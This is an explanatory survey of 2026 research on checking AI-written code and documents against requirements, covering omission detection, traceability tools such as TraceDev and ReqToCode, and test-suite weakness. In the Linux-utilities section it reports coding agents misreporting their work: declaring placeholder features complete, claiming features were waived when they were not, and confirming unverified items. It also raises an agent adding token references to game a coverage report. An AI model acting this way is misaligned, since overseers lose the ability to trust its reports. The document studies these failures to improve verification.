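In the formal version, *V* is the set of all candidates, *S\** the set of valid ones, and *Ŝ* the set on the list. The reviewer can test any candidate and learn without error whether it belongs to *S\**. It can test fewer than |*V* \ *Ŝ*| candidates, the number outside the list, and has no other information about *S\**.

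1. Every over-inclusion is on the list, so the reviewer finds them all by testing each entry once.
2. At least one candidate outside the list goes untested. Call it *w*. Now take two possible valid sets, *S*₁ and *S*₂, which are identical except that *w* belongs only to *S*₂. The reviewer gets the same answers whichever set is the true one. If the list equals *S*₁, it is complete in the first case and lacks *w* in the second, and nothing the reviewer has learned separates the two cases.

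If the status field accepted only 20 words and five were on the list, the reviewer would need 15 further questions to check the rest, and asking only 14 would leave one word unchecked. If the field accepts any text, the reviewer can never finish checking.

This argument is about information, and it applies to people as much as to language models. The reviewer might still think of "returned", since most shops take returns, and one question would then reveal the gap. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish an omission that nobody can notice from one whose absence nobody can certify. A reviewer may notice several omissions, but when it stops finding them, it can't conclude that none are left.

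This changes if the reviewer has a *coverage certificate*, which is reliable outside information about the complete set, such as its size or required categories. If the reviewer learns that the shop has six statuses, it knows that the checklist lacks one, though not which. If it learns that there must be a status for what happens after delivery, it also knows what kind of status to look for, but it still has to name it. When nobody knows the complete set, which is often why someone asked a model to write the list, nobody can supply the certificate.

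### What reviewers add when they look for omissions

To measure how often models notice omissions, the researchers took 240 sets of synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. They made two faulty versions of each set, one with two wrong words added and one with two valid words removed. The reviewing model received a definition, an example sentence and one version of the set, and listed the words it would remove and those it would add.

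| Reviewer | Wrong words caught | Missing words found | Removals per correct list | Additions per correct list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 2.06 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.83 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 1.09 | 5.46 |

The 72B model found far more of the missing words than the smaller models, but it also proposed an average of 5.46 additions per list for lists that needed none. The lists held three to eight words, so accepting every proposal would have doubled many of them. Some of these additions may have been right, because WordNet leaves out some synonyms.

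A second test removed that doubt by giving GPT-5.1 a set of 15 words, a rule such as "contains a double letter", and a proposed list of the words that satisfy the rule. The model could find any omission by checking the 15 words. It caught 94.3% of the planted wrong words and 63.6% of the missing ones, but it also proposed additions to 54.4% of the lists that were already complete and removals from 64.0% of them.

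Chen and colleagues subtract these false alarm rates from the detection rates, which leaves about 30 percentage points for wrong words and 9 for missing words. The 9 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The subtraction seems too harsh, because the model gets credit for an omission only if it names the missing word, while any addition to a complete list counts as a false alarm. On the synonyms, the same calculation gives minus 27 points for omissions, which mostly reflects how freely GPT-5.1 adds words. Even so, a reviewer that proposes additions to half of all complete lists is not a reliable check of whether a list is complete.

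### Judging entries and writing the list

Models are better at judging one candidate than at listing all the valid ones. On the 15-word task, Qwen2.5 72B reached an F1 of 77% when it judged each word separately and 48% when it wrote out the list all at once. Without reasoning, GPT-5.1 scored 93% and 67%, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 96% and 88%.

Reasoning nearly closed this gap. GPT-5.1's lists reached 98% and Opus's 96%, presumably because the models could go through the words one by one before answering. Writing the rule as a short Python function and running it also worked, and even the 3B Qwen model scored 99.9% that way.

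Few specifications come with such a rule. When the researchers asked models to write tests for a function from its description, which is closer to writing requirements, reasoning raised Opus's F1 from 65% to 86% but didn't help GPT-5.1. Faulty tests usually contained an invented or miscalculated expectation. For example, for a function that separates groups of parentheses, Qwen2.5 14B wrote tests that required an error for malformed input, which the description never mentions. The tests rejected the benchmark's own correct solution.

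That suggests an easy check, running the tests on a solution known to be correct and discarding any suite that rejects it. For the four Qwen models, this cut the share of correct solutions rejected from 58–81% to about 5% or less, although only 20% to 39% of the suites remained. A team could likewise try its list of requirements on an earlier piece of good work. This would expose some invented rows, but it would not detect missing ones.

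### Splitting a specification into rows

When a model splits a specification into rows, it leaves out many requirements, even though having the source text should make the task easier than recalling synonyms. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) compares the requirements that a model extracted from informal specifications with 71 that people had listed by hand. The model missed 28, a recall of 60.6%. In one scenario, it left out battery charge and human fatigue, although it had captured such constraints in two others.

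The same pattern appears in banking. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay a seller who presents the right documents, and an examiner has to work out from the letter what to check. In *From Letter-of-Credit Requirements to Executable Specifications* (2026), the simplest method found only 51% of the required checks, though 87% of the checks it listed were correct.

*RubricBench* (2026) compares grading criteria written by models with criteria written by people. The best method recovered 53.8% of the human criteria, and it had some human-written criteria to start from. This figure measures agreement with the human list, which may itself have gaps. In one of the benchmark's examples, a good answer had to admit that the task was infeasible. The model's criteria instead covered details such as which software libraries the answer used, so a misleading answer passed.

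The finished matrix does not show that a row is missing. If the model drops the last sentence of the password-reset specification, the matrix has four rows instead of five and loses its only "unaddressed" verdict, so the feature looks better than it did with the full list.

Even a mathematical proof covers only the requirements that were written down, so it can't compensate for a missing row. *claimcheck* (2026) gives the example of a sorting program that a verifier proves will produce its output in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass the same proof, because the specification doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input. The tool has a model translate the formal specification back into plain English without seeing the original request, so the model can't use the request to fill in what the specification omits. A team could do the same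 with a matrix by giving a second model only the rows, asking it to describe the product, and comparing the description with the specification.

The specification can also provide a partial coverage certificate. If the team numbers its sentences and requires each one to have at least one row, or a note explaining why it has none, the omission of the sign-out sentence becomes obvious. But a sentence with one row passes even if some of its clauses have no row, so a requirement with several statements, like the one for Mars Polar Lander, needs a number for each clause.

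To find what the specification leaves out, such as the limit on reset emails, the team would need an outside source, for example a checklist of common attacks on password resets.

Other systems ask a model to look for gaps directly. In *ReqGenX* (2026), one model splits a requirements document into single statements, and a second checks each set for missing ideas and bad splits. *Rubricon* (2026) starts from an answer written to satisfy the current grading criteria. A reviewer lists what that answer still lacks, and a model turns the valid gaps into new criteria. Its prompt warns against gaps that matter only to that answer's approach.

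Repeating the extraction may also help. On the 15-word task, 16 lists from Qwen2.5 72B together contained 84% of the valid words, compared with 54% for a single list. These methods can find missing rows, but they can't show that none remain. GPT-5.1's record on complete lists also suggests that many proposed rows will be unnecessary, so each new row should quote the clause it comes from. If there is no such clause, the reviewer should raise the row as a question with whoever wrote the specification rather than report a fault against it.

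### Planted faults in the work of research agents

Even if the list of requirements were complete, some faults would not fall under any single entry. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models notice faults in the work of research agents, which are programs that search for information over many steps and then write a report with sources.

The REFLECT benchmark contains 472 pairs, each made up of an agent's original work and a copy in which a language model has planted one fault in a single step or passage. Of these faults, 140 are in the agents' reasoning, 132 in their use of tools and 200 in their reports. Two annotators checked that the planted fault was present in the copy and absent from the original, and that the edit had introduced no other major fault.

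A judge scores the two versions separately and succeeds only if it gives the original the higher score. Ties count as failures, so a judge that gives everything a 4 out of 5 would get 0%, whereas the paired measure in the clinical study would give it 50%. Some of these failures therefore come from coarse scoring rather than an inability to detect faults.

Fourteen models, all released by spring 2026, judged the work as a whole and scored qualities such as coherence and factual accuracy separately. The table gives the success rates of four of the models.

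| Planted fault | Pairs | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: shallow reflection | 40 | 57.5% | 30.0% | 40.0% | 15.0% |
| Reasoning: repetitive searches | 29 | 48.3% | 37.9% | 41.4% | 20.7% |
| Reasoning: omitted or invented evidence | 71 | 38.0% | 19.7% | 33.8% | 21.1% |
| Tools: wrong tool | 11 | 36.4% | 63.6% | 90.9% | 81.8% |
| Tools: wrong or incomplete query, irrelevant results | 67 | 28.4% | 59.7% | 55.2% | 49.3% |
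| Tools: claims that the sources don't support | 54 | 24.1% | 46.3% | 37.0% | 51.9% |
| Report: incomplete coverage or drift from the topic | 58 | 43.1% | 39.7% | 39.7% | 29.3% |
| Report: bad citations, missing evidence or invented facts | 83 | 43.4% | 51.8% | 33.7% | 37.3% |
| Report: poor expression | 30 | 43.3% | 43.3% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| Report: incoherence | 29 | 65.5% | 55.2% | 48.3% | 48.3% |

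No judge did well in every category. GPT-OSS-120B had the best overall score on reasoning, 45.7%, but caught only 27.3% of the tool faults. GPT-5.3-Codex led on tools with 54.5% and on reports with 47.5%. The high figures for choosing the wrong tool come from only 11 pairs.

Some of the planted faults are also tiny. One changes "admits" to "admit" in one sentence, and it is reasonable for a judge not to lower a long report's score for that.

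### Fine-grained and holistic judging

The researchers then had four of the models judge one part at a time. For reasoning faults, the fine-grained judge received the research question, all the earlier steps and the one step it had to score. For reports, it scored a single passage. These are the success rates when the prompt named the qualities to score:

| Judge | Reasoning, holistic | Reasoning, fine-grained | Report, holistic | Report, fine-grained |
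|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 20.0% | 14.5% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 55.7% | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 55.4% | 32.5% | 56.9% |

Narrowing what the models saw helped all of them, but on reports it wasn't enough by itself. When the prompt asked for one overall score per passage, GPT-5.4 fell from 55.3% to 34.8% and Gemini from 56.9% to 23.2%. On reasoning steps, each model did about equally well with either prompt.

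The fine-grained judge also had an advantage that a real reviewer wouldn't have, because it was given the step or passage that contained the fault. A reviewer of an unfamiliar report would have to score every passage and could raise a false alarm on any of them. The study doesn't measure how often the judges mark down sound passages.

Fine-grained judging divides the work under review into parts, while itemized review divides up the requirements and lets the reviewer search the whole work for each one. In both, each verdict concerns only a small part of the problem.

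For GPT-5.4 and Gemini, the better method depended on the fault. Fine-grained judging did better on missing evidence, incomplete coverage, poor expression and repetitive searches. One case of incomplete coverage was in a report's explanation of the Black-Litterman model, a method of choosing investments. The original passage describes how the model starts with an estimate from the market and adjusts it using the investor's views. The edited passage says only that the model combines the two. This loss of detail is easy to miss in a long report but noticeable when the passage is read on its own.

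Holistic judging did better on shallow reflection and drift from the topic. In one example, an agent was researching what drives Ethiopian universities to adopt digital teaching. The edit replaced a sentence about whether the universities were ready for it with one about students being overwhelmed by badly designed learning software. The new sentence is fluent and still about digital teaching, so the drift is clearer to someone following the argument of the whole report.

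Repetitive searches resemble a fault of the whole, since no search is repetitive by itself. The fine-grained judge could still identify them because it also had the earlier steps and could see that the agent had already looked for the same information. Detecting such a problem seems to depend on seeing both parts of it, which a reviewer that checks requirements separately often won't.

### Two requirements that lock a user out

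Suppose the website's owner adds two requirements to the password-reset feature:

> R6. After five wrong passwords in a row, the account locks, and only a successful reset unlocks it.
>
> R7. As an exception to R1, the site sends no reset email for a locked account, so that nobody can flood the owner's inbox.

The programmer implements both. For R6, the reviewer finds the code that counts wrong passwords and locks the account, and the line in `complete_reset` that unlocks it. The R6 test requests a link, locks the account, and then uses the link. It passes. For R7, `request_reset` stops before sending anything if the account is locked, and the R7 test passes too. R1 still works for accounts that aren't locked. The reviewer correctly marks all three rows "met".

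But a user who mistypes the password five times and then asks for a reset link can never get back in, because only a reset unlocks the account and the site won't send the link.

Backward tracing doesn't help, because every line traces to a requirement. A reviewer that judges one function at a time would judge both correct. A holistic reviewer sees both functions and could find the problem by following one user through the site, from the fifth wrong password to the email that never arrives. But holistic judges often missed the faults in REFLECT, so they can't be relied on to find this one.

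Models are more likely to acknowledge a conflict between instructions when asked about it directly. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) tested models with pairs of incompatible instructions about which persona to adopt. The models acknowledged a conflict in 72% of responses when asked whether the two instructions could be satisfied together, but in only 22% when doing a task under both.

A reviewer could ask such a question about every pair of requirements. *Towards Energy-aware Requirements Dependency Classification* (2026) includes a prompt that does this and defines a conflict as two requirements that cannot both be satisfied. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 21 for seven requirements to 19,900 for 200. The definition might also fail here, because the code satisfies both R6 and R7.

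A better question is whether any user can end up in a state with no way out. Once someone has asked this and found the lockout, the team can add the row "The owner of a locked account can regain access", which an itemized reviewer can check in later reviews.

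## TraceDev: keeping the links while agents write the code

Most of the reviewers so far received finished work and had to match its parts to the requirements. In *TraceDev*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a team of agents that records these links as it writes the code and uses missing links to decide what to fix.

The TraceDev paper opens with an example from eTour, the tourism system that Banerjee and colleagues also used to test link recovery. The use case ModifyCulturalHeritage describes how an agency changes the record of a cultural site, and one of its entry conditions is that the agency has logged in. ChatDev, an older team of agents that take on job roles and talk to each other, wrote code for it using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The code followed the main sequence of steps but left out the login condition, an omission that someone who only tried out the editing would have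 missed.

### Five agents and one graph

TraceDev divides the work among five agents, all running on the same language model.

1. The *Refiner* rewrites the use case in a standard form and supplies missing subjects. "Check that username and password have length ≥ 5", for example, becomes a sentence about what the system checks. A parser rejects any version that breaks the format.
2. The *Designer* writes a class diagram, which lists the classes and their methods, and a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which objects call each other.
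3. The *Developer* writes the code from these diagrams.
4. The *Tester* reads the refined use case and the code, writes unit tests and runs them. Failures go back to the Developer, up to five times.
5. The *Validator* builds a graph that links the refined use case to the design and the design to the code.

Each actor, entry or exit condition, step and quality requirement in the use case becomes a node in the graph, as does each class, method, relation and message in the design. Each code file is also a node. To link a requirement to the design, the Validator asks the language model which design elements are relevant to it. To link the design to the code, it uses a parser to look for a matching definition or method call.

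The Validator then looks for missing links. If nothing in the diagrams corresponds to the condition "The agency has logged in", the condition has no outgoing link, and the Validator reports it to the Designer. If the Designer adds a method `isLoggedIn` but the Developer doesn't write it, the link from the design to the code is missing, and the report goes to the Developer. The cycle can repeat up to three times. It matters which agent gets the report because the Developer works from the diagrams and may never learn of a condition missing from them.

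Chen and colleagues write that the graph reveals both unimplemented and incorrectly implemented requirements, but the procedure they describe detects only the first kind. An `isLoggedIn` method that always returns true has a definition, so the parser finds a match, as it does for a correct method that nothing calls. Only the Tester could catch these errors, and the graph doesn't include its tests, so nobody can look up whether a test covers the login condition. DO-178C, the aviation standard, requires links to tests as well.

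A false link can hide a gap here, as it does in a matrix. For example, the model might link the login condition to a class called `Agency` because both mention the agency. The researchers don't account for this harm. They discuss false links that cause unnecessary checks or changes, and they limit the number of repair rounds partly for this reason. They wanted a graph good enough to guide repairs rather than a perfect one, and they give no precision or recall for its links.

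### Results on eTour and SMOS

The experiments used eTour and SMOS, a school administration system with 67 use cases. ChatDev and MetaGPT, another team of agents with job titles such as product manager and engineer, did the same tasks with the same models.

To score the results, the researchers had a language model write test cases in plain English from each use case and the original program's code. They kept the 2,141 tests that the original program passed. *Semantic coverage* is the share of these tests for which DeepSeek-V3.2, voting three times, judged that the new code implements the behaviour. The researchers then adapted the tests that passed this check and ran them on the new code to get the *success rate*. Each cell below shows semantic coverage, then success rate.

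| Dataset | Model | ChatDev | MetaGPT | TraceDev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eTour | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.3% / 23.4% | 41.0% / 18.7% | 71.7% / 53.6% |
| SMOS | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.5% / 24.7% | 37.4% / 12.9% | 70.1% / 56.8% |
| eTour | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.6% / 16.5% | 37.0% / 20.0% | 54.8% / 47.2% |
| SMOS | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.5% / 16.8% | 33.4% / 16.0% | 58.6% / 44.8% |

TraceDev's success rate was more than twice that of either competitor in every row. A smaller run with GPT-5 mini, on a fifth of the use cases, gave a similar result: 51.8% for TraceDev, 25.5% for MetaGPT and 7.1% for ChatDev. Three developers also rated the code for 20 use cases on a scale from 1 to 4. TraceDev averaged at least 3.6 in each setting, and the others stayed below 3.

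DeepSeek judged code that it had partly written itself. This probably doesn't explain TraceDev's lead, because all three systems in each row used the same model and would have benefited alike. The choice of tests is a bigger problem. The researchers would have thrown out any test that failed on the original program, including tests for requirements that the program doesn't meet. If the login check in the original eTour code was handled in some other part of the system, no surviving test would require it. The prompt also called for tests of every branch in the original code, so some of them may check for behaviour that the use case never mentions.

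TraceDev used between 47,000 and 110,000 tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per use case. This was about as many as ChatDev or fewer, while MetaGPT used at least 193,000. With Gemini, TraceDev was slower than both, taking 385 seconds per eTour use case compared with 220 for ChatDev and 169 for MetaGPT. The researchers attribute the time mainly to the Validator's repeated checks.

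### Tracing or extra rounds of work?

Chen and colleagues removed the agents one at a time to find out what each contributes, using eTour and DeepSeek-V3.2. Without the Validator, coverage fell from 54.8% to 39.9%, slightly below ChatDev's 41.6%, so TraceDev's lead in coverage depends entirely on that agent. Without the Tester, the success rate fell from 47.2% to 13.9%, although the programs were almost as long as before. Running the code and repairing what fails seems to matter most for whether the programs work.

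Removing the Validator removes both the links and up to three rounds of repair. No variant kept the rounds without the links, for example by telling the Designer and the Developer three times to look for anything missing, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the 15-point difference in coverage. Using more tokens doesn't alone explain TraceDev's lead over the other teams, since MetaGPT used almost six times as many in this setting and did worse. But MetaGPT may have used them for things other than repair.

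Other experiments suggest that extra rounds can account for much or little of such a gain. In *SCOPE*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic that lists the requirements a program must meet and checks the draft against them. One task was to count the three-digit even numbers that a set of digits can form. The draft wrongly counted 022, and the critic pointed to the rule the draft had broken. The table shows the share of problems solved.

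| Feedback to the coding model | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench (Hard) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 34.5% |
| Free-form (Reflexion) | 36.6% | 36.5% |
| Itemized (SCOPE) | 39.4% | 42.6% |

Free-form feedback accounted for 16 of the 19 points gained on LiveCodeBench, but only 2 of the 8 gained on BigCodeBench. The critic's special training may explain some of the remaining gain, so that gain isn't a clean measure of what the list adds.

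*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) includes the kind of control that TraceDev lacks. Very small models got four more attempts at 290 problems that they had failed eight times. They solved 26 when shown their failed code with facts from running it, and 11 when meaningless bullet points of the same shape replaced those facts. But they also solved 26 when they started afresh each time with no feedback. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment with a small model, on household tasks in a text-based simulator. A team of planner, executor and critic had no significant advantage over one agent with the same budget for optimizing its prompts.

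Larger models make better use of feedback, so these results may not carry over to TraceDev. A report that names the missing login condition also gives the Developer more information than a request to try again. Some of the 15 points probably come from the tracing, but nobody has measured how many.

### How independent the check is

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer with no outside specification can only check the code against itself. TraceDev's Validator has a list of requirements to check against, but that list comes from the Refiner, which runs on the same model as the Developer. If the Refiner drops the login condition while tidying the use case, the graph doesn't show the loss, just as a matrix doesn't show a missing row. The parser checks the form of the refined text but doesn't compare it with the original.

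The same model also decides whether a design element is relevant to a requirement. If it misread the requirement when it wrote the design, it may well misread it again when it looks for the link. The parser that links the design to the code isn't affected by the model's misreadings, but it only confirms that the code contains something with the right name.

Another weakness of the Tester is that it sees the code before it writes the tests. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs written by five language models and asked the same models for tests. Tests based only on the task description caught 25% of the faults, while tests that a model wrote later in the conversation that had produced the faulty code caught 14%. In a fresh conversation with both the description and the code, which is closest to the Tester's situation,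 detection was about 13 points lower than with the description alone. The description hardly helped when the models could see the code. Asking the model to reason step by step didn't solve the problem.

Code and tests can also contain the same mistake even when it wasn't copied from one to the other. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined cases in which agents' own tests had passed faulty engineering programs. In 28.5% of them, the program and the calculation used to check it relied on the same error or unchecked assumption.

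Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, tested a more independent setup. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small web services and its own tests for them. A second copy of the model, which had not seen the first copy's conversation, wrote tests from the specification before it could read the code, and added more afterwards. The researchers then ran both sets of tests on versions of the services with 46 planted faults.

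| Tests written by | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% |
| A fresh copy, from the specification only | 90.6% |
| A fresh copy, with the code in view | 93.7% |
| A fresh copy, specification first and then code | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, specification first and then code | 85.1% |

Seeing the code did no harm here, but all the code that the model saw was correct. Konstantinou and colleagues used only faulty code, so the two results are compatible. This result therefore doesn't cover faulty code, where a tester is most needed. Part of the improvement may also come from extra work, because the fresh copy received altered programs that its tests had failed to catch and could write more tests for them. GPT-5.5 may have done poorly because it is a weaker tester, so its result doesn't show that using another company's model is useless.

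Different models don't guarantee independent mistakes either. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had agents based on many models implement one missile-defence specification. They then ran a million inputs through the 48 programs that passed an entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Combining three programs by vote still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, so a partly independent check can be worth having.

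Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a measure of how far a checker shares the builder's blind spots:

coincident-failure ratio = miss rate on the builder's own faults ÷ miss rate on faults planted independently

A ratio of 1 indicates independence. If the Validator misses 30 of 100 conditions that people deleted from finished programs, but 60 of every 100 that the Developer left out by itself, the ratio is 2. The planted faults should be about as hard to spot as real ones, because if they are easier, the ratio will exaggerate the problem. TraceDev's published results don't include this comparison.

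### Requirements as names in the code

*ReqToCode*, by Thorsten Schlathölter, offers a simpler way to keep links during development. It makes each requirement a named element of the program. A tool generates the names from the official list of requirements, and programmers refer to them in the code and the tests. The compiler, which translates the code into a program that can run, rejects any name that doesn't exist. It doesn't check an ordinary comment such as "implements R5", which can stay in the code for years after someone has deleted or renumbered the requirement.

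For the password-reset feature, the generated part and one of the functions might look like this:

```
// generated from the specification
enum Reset { R1, R2, R3, R4, R5 }

// written by the programmer
Message completeReset(String token, String newPassword) {
    trace(Reset.R3);    // the link works only once
    trace(Reset.R5);    // a reset ends all sessions
    Entry entry = resets.find(token);
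    if (entry == null) return message("reset.invalid");
    users.setPassword(entry.userId, newPassword);
    resets.delete(token);
    return message("reset.done");
}
```

If the programmer types `Reset.R8`, the program doesn't compile. If the website's owner withdraws R5, the tool marks it as deprecated, and programmers see a warning wherever the code refers to it. After a grace period, the tool deletes the name, and the program won't compile until someone removes or redirects any remaining references.

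A change in wording is harder to detect. If the owner shortens the expiry time in R2 from 30 minutes to 15, the name stays the same and everything still compiles. ReqToCode therefore compares the date of the change with the date of the last edit to the code that refers to R2. If the code is older, someone should look at it. But an unrelated edit to the same code, such as reformatting, would make it newer than the requirement and clear this warning.

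The names and the references are both part of the code, so a team can open any saved version, such as last March's release, and count the references to see which requirements its code covered. A separate spreadsheet usually describes only the version it was last updated for. In an example from the paper, a requirement to log validation failures has no references in the code or the tests, so the gap shows up immediately.

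### A reference is a claim

Suppose the programmer also adds references to R1 and R2 in the function that requests a reset, forgets R4, and adds the matching references to the three tests. The middle columns show the numbers the coverage report would contain. The last column shows what the code does, which the tool can't fill in.

| Requirement | References in code | References in tests | Behaviour of the code |
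|---|---|---|---|
| R1: emails a reset link | 1 | 1 | Sends the link |
| R2: link expires after 30 minutes | 1 | 1 | Stores the expiry time but never checks it |
| R3: link works only once | 1 | 1 | Refuses a used link |
| R4: same message for every address | 0 | 0 | Shows the same message, if both entries have the same wording |
| R5: reset ends all sessions | 1 | 0 | Leaves the sessions open |

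The report counts four of the five requirements as covered, but the code doesn't fully meet two of those four. The fifth looks unaddressed but may be met. The compiler has confirmed that R5 exists and is mentioned in `completeReset`, but it can't check whether the function does what R5 requires.

*ReqToCode* acknowledges both problems, stating that the method guarantees "structural presence, not semantic correctness" and can't detect an implementation that has no reference. It is less careful about AI-written code, wrongly claiming that code without a valid reference won't compile, whoever wrote it. Only a reference to a nonexistent requirement stops the program from compiling, and code with no references compiles normally.

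This matters with coding agents because adding a reference is much easier than adding a feature. An agent told to bring coverage to 100% could put `trace(Reset.R4)` almost anywhere. Human programmers could do the same, but they are more likely to remember which references they added only to satisfy the tool. The paper reports no experiment on how accurate such references are. Its evidence that the method is practical is that Schlathölter uses Ariadne, his implementation, to develop Ariadne itself.

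The references could still make an itemized review easier. Schlathölter suggests having a language model judge whether the code at each reference plausibly implements the requirement. For R5, the reviewer can go straight to `completeReset` and check whether anything there, or in the functions it calls, ends the user's sessions. If it finds nothing, it should search the rest of the codebase before reporting R5 as unaddressed, in case the reference is in the wrong place. R4 has no reference, so the reviewer has to search the codebase for it.

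## Ten Linux utilities audited against a feature checklist

TraceDev and ReqToCode both record links while someone writes the code. A team can also finish the program first and then have a separate agent compare it with a list of requirements. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) did this with ten well-known Linux programs. They include `cat`, which prints files; `grep`, which searches text for a pattern; `less`, which shows a long text one screen at a time; and `make`, which works out and runs the steps needed to build software.

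Claude Code agents, led by the model Opus 4.8, wrote new versions of all ten utilities in C, using each program's published manual as the specification. They could not run the existing versions or read their source code, although the model may have seen that code in training. The shortest new program has about 400 lines and the longest, `less`, has almost 20,000.

### The checklist and the auditor

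The work had five stages.

1. An agent reads the manual and writes a checklist with one entry for each documented behaviour. It turns each entry into test cases and adds any tests that the public project has released.
2. An agent designs the program and lists the places where the manual is silent or ambiguous. A person decides what the program should do there.
3. Agents write the code, one checklist entry at a time, and run the tests after each.
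4. An auditor compares the program with the manual, the checklist, the tests and the design.
5. Another agent looks for security flaws. After each repair, the program goes back through stage 4.

The auditor starts in a clean context, which means that it has not seen the conversation in which the other agents wrote the code. It reads the source, builds the program and tries it on selected inputs. It then returns one of three verdicts:

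- *Accept*: the auditor found no missing feature and no departure from the manual.
- *Kick back*: a required behaviour is missing or wrong. The findings go to the coding agent, and a new audit follows the repair.
- *Escalate*: the manual is ambiguous, and a person has to decide.

A program was complete when it built cleanly, passed all the stage 1 tests and received an "accept", and when the agents had implemented or explicitly deferred every checklist entry. They could defer only entries that did not apply to the target system, such as behaviour documented for another platform.

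Each verdict covers a whole program. The password-reset matrix had a verdict and a citation for every requirement, but Shafique and colleagues describe no such record for the checklist entries, so their audit falls between itemized and holistic review. That could matter, because in the clinical-notes experiment a list in the prompt helped much less than separate verdicts on its items. The study shows which faults an auditor with a checklist missed, but it can't show whether the checklist helped, because the researchers ran no holistic audit for comparison.

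### Eleven options that did nothing

In `less`, eleven command-line options (settings that the user types after the program's name) had no effect. The code recognized each option and stored its value, but no other part of the program used that value. These defects remained after four audit rounds, when 1,217 of the 1,221 tests passed.

This is the same kind of fault as in R2, the reset link that never expired, and the right verdict would again be "partly met". Users can easily overlook it because the program accepts the option without an error message and carries on as before.

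A requirement can also be lost between the design and the code. The design for `less` correctly listed incremental scrolling as a requirement for several documented options, but the coding agents never built it, and `less` accepted those options but they had no effect.

The coding agents' own reports were little help. Some agents declared a feature complete when they had written only a placeholder. Others skipped a feature and claimed it had been waived, though neither the plan nor the human operator had waived it. Asking for an item-by-item check doesn't necessarily solve this. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a developer who asked an agent to re-verify a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent reported all 10 items complete. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got an error, because the database had no column for it.

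`grep` had a different kind of fault, a missing option that the manual describes. A checklist should catch this, but four audit rounds, the agents' tests and the public project's tests all missed it before a later round found it. The documentation runs to about 17 pages, so the checklist may have left the option out. That would also explain why the agents' tests missed it, because they were based on the checklist. Shafique and colleagues don't report whether the checklist included the option.

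### What a test has to show

Some of the agents' tests checked only that the program accepted an option. This is weak evidence, because a program can accept an option without implementing it correctly. For example, according to GNU's *General Output Control*, a page of the `grep` manual, `-m` followed by a number stops `grep` after that many matching lines. Zero stops it immediately, and `-1` means no limit. A test that checks only whether `-m` is accepted doesn't check any of these behaviours.

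Suppose a file contains five lines with the word "error". The table shows how three versions of `grep` would perform on four possible tests: one that stores the number but ignores it, one that applies the number but rejects negative values, and a correct one.

| Test | Ignores the number | Refuses negative numbers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| `-m 2` runs without an error message | Pass | Pass | Pass |
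| `-m 2` prints exactly the first two lines | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| `-m 0` prints nothing | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| `-m -1` prints all five lines | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The first test gives the same result for all three versions. The version that ignores the number passes the last test, because printing everything happens to be correct in that case. A reviewer who sees "four tests, all passing" beside a checklist entry therefore needs to know what the tests compare.

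Shafique and colleagues suggest, but have not tried, a separate review of the test suite to distinguish tests that check what the program does from tests that only check whether it runs or accepts an option. A simpler check for unused options would be to list where the code reads each option's stored value. An option whose value is never read does nothing. This check wouldn't catch an option whose value the program reads but handles wrongly.

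Other projects have weak tests too. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents detailed specifications of 165 command-line applications and asked for a complete set of tests for each. The researchers then ran the tests on about 74 faulty versions of each application, each of which broke a single requirement.

| Model | Faulty versions caught | Tests that a correct program passes |
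|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% |

The better models rarely wrote a wrong test, but their tests missed about half or more of the broken requirements. The models understood the specifications well enough, since the programs that Opus and Astra wrote from the same texts passed over 90% of the reference tests. Giving Sol a working copy of each application to try out barely changed its result (38.1%). The agents often wrote too few tests or left out a combination of inputs.

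One faulty version has a problem much like the one in `less`. The application should write a completion script for the Elvish shell, which lets the shell finish half-typed commands, but the faulty version writes one for another shell, Zsh. Opus's test requests the Elvish script but checks only that the result is long and mentions the application's commands, so the Zsh script passes.

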